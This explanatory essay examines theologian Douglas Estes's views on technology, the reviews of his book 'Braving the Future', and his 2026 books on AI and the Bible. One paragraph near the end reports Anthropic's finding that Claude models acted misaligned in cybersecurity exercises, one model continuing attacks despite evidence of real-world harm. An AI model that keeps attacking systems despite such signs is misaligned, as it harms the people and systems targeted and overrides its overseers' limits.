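The ability to love doesn't protect anyone from exploitation either, since people can love and other people exploit them all the time. A machine that could really love might suffer a great deal from being used, while one that feels nothing can't, so makers who followed Estes's advice could create a victim where there was none before. They might not know it, because a chatbot can produce affectionate sentences whether or not it feels anything. Estes's best answer is his demand that creators serve what they create, but he does not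 say what a company would owe to a machine that could love.

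## What does he say about AI and the technologies to come?

Estes gave his fullest account of new technology in *Braving the Future: Christian Faith in a World of Limitless Tech*, which Herald Press published in October 2018. He calls himself a tech optimist and sees technologies as tools. He wants Christians to decide what they think of a tool before everyone is using it. Since that book, his work has narrowed to AI and the Bible, the subject of both books he edited in 2026.

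### *Braving the Future*

Each of the eight chapters covers one technology: virtual reality, autonomous machines, gene editing, AI, brain-computer interfaces, intelligent robots, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and cybernetics (here, joining machines to the human body). Jon Sherwood points out in a *Book Review* for the Christian website Renew.org that the technologies are ordered from the nearest to the most distant. Estes introduces most of them through a science-fiction film, partly to show what audiences already assume about the technology. He then considers the technology in light of Christian doctrines such as redemption or God's omniscience.

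The pace of change worries Estes. His father, a former NASA engineer, could not learn to use a computer with a mouse, according to a 2018 press release from the publisher MennoMedia (*Should the Church embrace or be wary of technology?*). Estes expects to look just as ignorant beside his own grandchildren.

Estes argues mainly against transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. He thinks most people have picked up its ideas from Hollywood without learning the name. His objection is based on aseity, the theological term for God's self-sufficiency, which means that God depends on nothing while everything else depends on God. In a passage that Sherwood quotes from page 47, Estes writes that transhumanist ideas bring "a spirit of aseity" with them, because they encourage people to evolve until they can rely wholly on themselves. He sees the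 same temptation even in everyday inventions such as Tylenol and salt-water pools, which help people feel that they already have everything they need.

The charge fits an attitude better than it fits the technology. Someone with a brain implant depends on more people than before, including a surgeon and a manufacturer, and also needs a power supply. Estes has a stronger case if he means that people who feel self-sufficient stop looking for God.

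He also spends a good deal of the book on the technological singularity, which he defines as a possible event in the near future when "the power of technology approaches the infinite". Writers on AI more often use the term for the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control the results. Estes's wording suits a theologian, since Christians believe that only God is infinite. Ted Lewis, a restorative justice trainer, reviewed the book for *Mennonite World Review* and took its main point to be that technology may make people more godlike but will never match the power of God.

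### The robot and the airport

Estes explained his idea of a tool to the writer Dorcas Cheng-Tozun in a 2018 Christianity Today interview, *He Makes Everything Beautiful in Its Time*. He described a continuum between two views of technology. At the instrumental end, technologies are tools whose effects depend on how people choose to use them. At the determinist end, a technology, once released, changes people and forces them to use it in ways they cannot control. He said many Christian thinkers lean towards the determinist end, but he leans towards the instrumental end because he doesn't want to excuse anyone from personal responsibility.

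Estes's example was a robot, recently built by a Japanese manufacturer, that installs drywall. On the instrumental view, price and social pressure have some influence on a homeowner, but the homeowner decides whether to use the robot. An owner who reprogrammed it to steal, as in the film *Robot & Frank*, would still be using a tool. On the determinist view, the same pressures build until the robot is the only practical way to repair a wall, and the homeowner has to use it.

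Cheng-Tozun then raised the harder case of facial recognition, which American airports had begun to use and which travellers could hardly avoid except by not flying. Estes agreed that telling people not to fly was too simple. He said that in a democracy enough people could rally against the technology to stop or limit it, and pointed out that a public outcry had already changed airport body scanners. "In a free society, instrumentalism still works," he said, though he thought this became much harder in a country like China.

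One homeowner decides whether to use the robot, but a whole society decides about the cameras, and a traveller on the losing side has to accept the result. Estes may well be right about the politics, but if so, a person's freedom depends on laws and elections, and he mentioned only the user's decision when he discussed the robot.

At other points in the interview he sounded closer to the determinists. He said the world would keep moving forward whether Christians liked it or not, and compared them to missionaries abroad, who waste their time if they debate the local culture. Christians are free to refuse a technology on grounds of conscience. Yet when Cheng-Tozun asked whether Christians should also try to shape the culture, he said this was one of his main reasons for writing the book. The two answers are compatible if nobody can halt technology in general but a society can steer particular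 uses.

### Why he is an optimist

Estes thinks technology amplifies whatever people do, as he said of the internet in 2009. It makes people who want to heal better at healing, but it also amplifies evil. He is less hopeful than most optimists because he believes people naturally want to rebel against God, and he expects someone to misuse every new invention, usually right away.

Given those beliefs, he needs a further reason for optimism, because amplifying a bad tendency makes it worse. His first reason is that societies have absorbed every earlier upheaval and will also absorb bio-hacking, in which people alter their own bodies. This relies on precedent, and nothing in the past resembles a singularity as Estes defines it. His second reason is that God does not change, whatever people invent. That may keep a believer calm, but it doesn't show that technology will improve anyone's life,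 since God would be just as unchanging in a catastrophe.

His temperament probably plays a part too. The reviewer for Canadian Mennonite thought that Estes could not hide his fascination with what technology might do. Estes writes that he would love to see the good humanity will have achieved by the 22nd century. He also wishes he could look through his grandparents' memories in electronic storage, instead of having only photographs.

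### Can a tool make people less human?

The passage hardest to reconcile with the rest of the book is on page 195, near the end. Estes writes that the more people use technology and commit to it, "the more it makes us a little less human". He expects that by the time of the singularity, a synthetic biology will have changed how people look, think and take in information. If this goes far enough, he writes, "we will barely be human".

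This is hard to reconcile with the instrumental view as he defines it. He told Cheng-Tozun that, according to determinists, "technology changes us and forces usage upon us", and on page 195 he accepts that technology changes us. He doesn't limit the warning to misuse. Even if he replied that people choose each step and so remain responsible for what they become, he would be conceding that tools can change their users in ways the users never intended, which is much of what determinists claim. Lewis also quotes Estes's prediction that future technologies will be "superior to humanity", and it is difficult to see how such technologies could remain simply our tools.

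The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, recommended the book overall but called the claim on page 195 false. The reviewer argued that people are human because God made them in his image, and that no device can change that. The reviewer acknowledged that Estes might have been trying to shock readers into taking the danger seriously.

Whether people become less human as they rely more on technology depends on what "human" means. If being human is a standing that God gives, nobody can lose any of it by using a machine. But if it is a way of living, with a body and among other people, technology might well erode it. Estes could mean this second sense, since his 2017 essay on robots explained the image of God mainly through relationships, which can weaken. Even so, the reviewer had good reason to resist the wording, because it seems to imply that someone with an artificial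 leg is less human than someone without one, which Estes surely doesn't believe.

Mennonite reviewers, who share his publisher's tradition, challenged him from the determinist side. Lewis described Estes's position as "optimistic-leaning realism" but was struck that Estes never discusses Jacques Ellul, the French Protestant thinker who argued that the pursuit of efficiency had escaped human control. Lewis wondered whether Estes found Ellul too pessimistic. The omission weakens the book because Ellul made the best-known Christian case for the view Estes rejects. An answer to him would have shown whether the instrumental view can explain pressures that no single user chose.

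The *Canadian Mennonite* reviewer compared the book with Daryl Culp's *Deus in Machina*, which covers most of the same technologies. Culp argues that technology separates people from their surroundings because it puts them "in a position of mastery". On this view, a tool affects its user even when the user means well. Both writers see technology as part of a human quest to be like God. Culp treats this quest as a constant danger, while Estes treats it more as something that could go wrong in the future. The reviewer found Estes more detailed and easier to read, but thought Culp asked deeper questions.

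These reviews are better evidence of the book's quality than the thirteen endorsements printed by Herald Press, several of which are by people with ties to Estes. Rebecca Randall was science editor at *Christianity Today*, which published his essays, and Todd Wilson co-founded the Center for Pastor Theologians, where Estes is a fellow. Cheng-Tozun also wrote an endorsement.

### How the forecasts have aged

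The Gospel Coalition's reviewer also objected that Estes gives too much space to the singularity, which might lead readers to think that the real revolution was still to come. The reviewer noted that AI was already used in drone warfare and ride-hailing apps, and that automated home-loan systems were already discriminating against applicants because of their race.

In the interview, Estes said that time was short, and pointed to the airport cameras and the drywall robot, both of which had appeared since he wrote the book. He said that anyone who thought such robots were generations away was mistaken. He also complained that people had usually started discussing recent technologies only after their launch. But he did not mention biased lending or drones, so he showed more urgency about the technologies that were arriving than about the harm AI was already doing.

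The order of the chapters now looks wrong in places. Estes put virtual reality first and AI fourth, but chatbots reached the general public four years after the book came out, while virtual reality is still a minority interest. Gene editing moved quickly, and in November 2018, a month after publication, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Estes's broader prediction, that ordinary people would struggle to keep up, has lasted better.

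AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a harder test of the tool view than a drywall robot. The AI company Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models and called the models' actions misaligned, though it found that they had never strayed from the exercises people gave them. Researchers altered one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and the model kept attacking while acknowledging that real-world harm was more likely. Estes can still hold the people who set such exercises responsible, but his claim that the way we use technology limits its power is harder to defend when a model continues despite signs that it could cause real harm.

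### From cyborgs to AI

Estes's optimism has never extended to transhumanism. In *Sin and the Cyborg*, a 2019 essay for the *Bulletin of Ecclesial Theology*, he criticised transhumanists for forgetting how much damage sin does and for expecting technology to cure it. The argument follows from his view of technology as an amplifier, since a stronger body or a faster mind only gives a sinful person more power. His objection would still apply if drugs or implants one day made people less cruel, as a transhumanist might suggest, because he thinks of sin as rebellion against God, which even a gentle person can commit.

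He published three chapters on technology in 2022. "Why We Get Technology Wrong" appeared in *Technē* (Hiestand and Wilson, 2022), a collection drawn from the Center for Pastor Theologians' 2019 conference. Another chapter discusses presence in *Bandersnatch*, a film from the television series *Black Mirror* that lets viewers choose what happens next.

The third, "Postdigital Humans: Technology and Divine Design", is directly relevant to page 195. According to a review of the collection it appeared in, Estes argues that human beings are already cyborgs, that a creator God made them to create, and that they become more human as their abilities grow. This is nearly the opposite of what he wrote in 2018. He may have changed his mind, or he may distinguish between technology that extends what people can do and technology that replaces their bodies.

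By then he was an advisor to AI and Faith. The first of his two 2026 books began at a conference on AI and the Bible that the organisation held with the Museum of the Bible in Washington in July 2024. He co-edited the second with Marcus Schwarting, AI and Faith's senior editor.

### AI as translator and interpreter

T&T Clark, an academic publisher, released *Artificial Intelligence for Bible Translation and Interpretation* on 19 February 2026. Some booksellers add *Using* to the start of the title. The Museum of the Bible describes it as the proceedings of the 2024 conference, and ten of the twelve speakers whose abstracts the museum published have chapters in it.

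The book's three parts cover AI and the Bible, AI and Bible translation, and AI and Bible interpretation. Estes wrote the introduction and two of the thirteen chapters. "AI in the Bible? A Way Forward" is in the first part, and "Generating Apocalypse: Artificial Intelligence and Apocalyptic Literature" is the last chapter of the third.

The translators at the conference were mostly hopeful about AI, within limits. Wes Viner's recap, Museum of the Bible's *Generating Wisdom* (2024), gives their unofficial motto as "augmentation, not automation". A program can produce a first draft or check one for accuracy, which may let small local teams do work that once needed money and staff from abroad. Schwarting presented a collection of 1,009 complete or partial Bible translations in 833 languages, for testing how well AI translates into languages with very little written material. Elizabeth Robar,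 a specialist in biblical languages, distinguished between jobs AI does well, jobs it can't yet do, and jobs nobody should ever give it because that would dehumanise the work.

Estes's own talk was an early version of his closing chapter. In his abstract for the Museum of the Bible, he rejects the common idea that AI is a sign of the apocalypse in the Book of Revelation. He writes that ancient apocalypses were also a kind of generative creation, because they worked with the audience's imagination to help people understand the future. He hopes that AI "may lead to the fulfillment of apocalypse (in a good way)".

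The first claim is useful because it gives anxious churchgoers a reason not to look for AI in Revelation. The hope needs more support. In Revelation, the new heaven and new earth come from God, and Estes had insisted in *Sin and the Cyborg* that technology cannot solve the deepest human problem. AI could perhaps help people imagine a renewed world, but that is much less than bringing one about.

### Forty passages

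*40 Bible Passages about AI: Scripture for an Age of Intelligent Machines* is a book for churches that Friendship Press scheduled for publication on 18 August 2026. It prints forty passages in a modern English translation, each with a short essay on why the text matters now. More than twenty scholars contributed. According to AI and Faith's *How to Use the Bible to Guide Our Artificial Intelligence Decisions*, Schwarting has a doctorate in computer science and works on AI for chemistry and materials science. Estes described himself as someone who knew the Bible and thought about AI, and Schwarting as the reverse.

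He said this in *How to Think about the Bible and AI with Douglas Estes*, an interview with Stark (2026), who contributed to the book. Edited collections usually take months or years, but Estes and Schwarting were working in "weeks, if not days", because writing about AI goes out of date so fast. They chose contributors who would need little correction, and commented on the contributors' biblical interpretation and understanding of AI. Finding enough contributors was difficult because the editors had already committed to forty passages in the book's title.

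Estes told Stark that people tend to begin with theology or ethics when they think about AI, and that Christians should begin with the Bible. Stark answers the objection that the Bible never mentions AI by saying that it applies to the people who now have to deal with AI, and that ancient people also knew of objects that seemed intelligent but were neither human nor divine. One of Stark's two essays is on 1 Corinthians 8:4–6, where Paul says that idols are nothing and that there is one God. Stark uses the passage to distinguish treating AI as a tool from treating it as an oracle, and argues that only the first is compatible with human responsibility before God. This is close to the instrumental view, but Stark is recommending how to use AI, whereas Estes had offered a theory of how technology affects people.

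An advantage of starting from the Bible is that a writer who has to explain a whole passage may find something inconvenient in it, whereas one who starts with a conclusion about AI can easily find a verse to support it. But choosing forty passages "about AI" requires some prior idea of what AI is and which human concerns it touches, so the selection already involves theology and ethics. Estes's earlier work relied more on doctrine. In 2017 he reasoned from the image of God, and in 2018 he compared new technologies with God's attributes.

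He had already given a reason for the change on page 132 of *Braving the Future*. A casual reading of the Bible was once enough for many situations, he wrote, but the faster the world changes, the harder it becomes to apply biblical truths to daily life. Christians therefore need to interpret the text more precisely and study its history more diligently. Such study takes time, and AI was changing so fast in 2026 that he and his contributors had very little. Estes hopes their book will stay current for a while because it deals with the Bible, but that depends on whether the essays explain their passages well enough to be useful once today's AI systems are obsolete.
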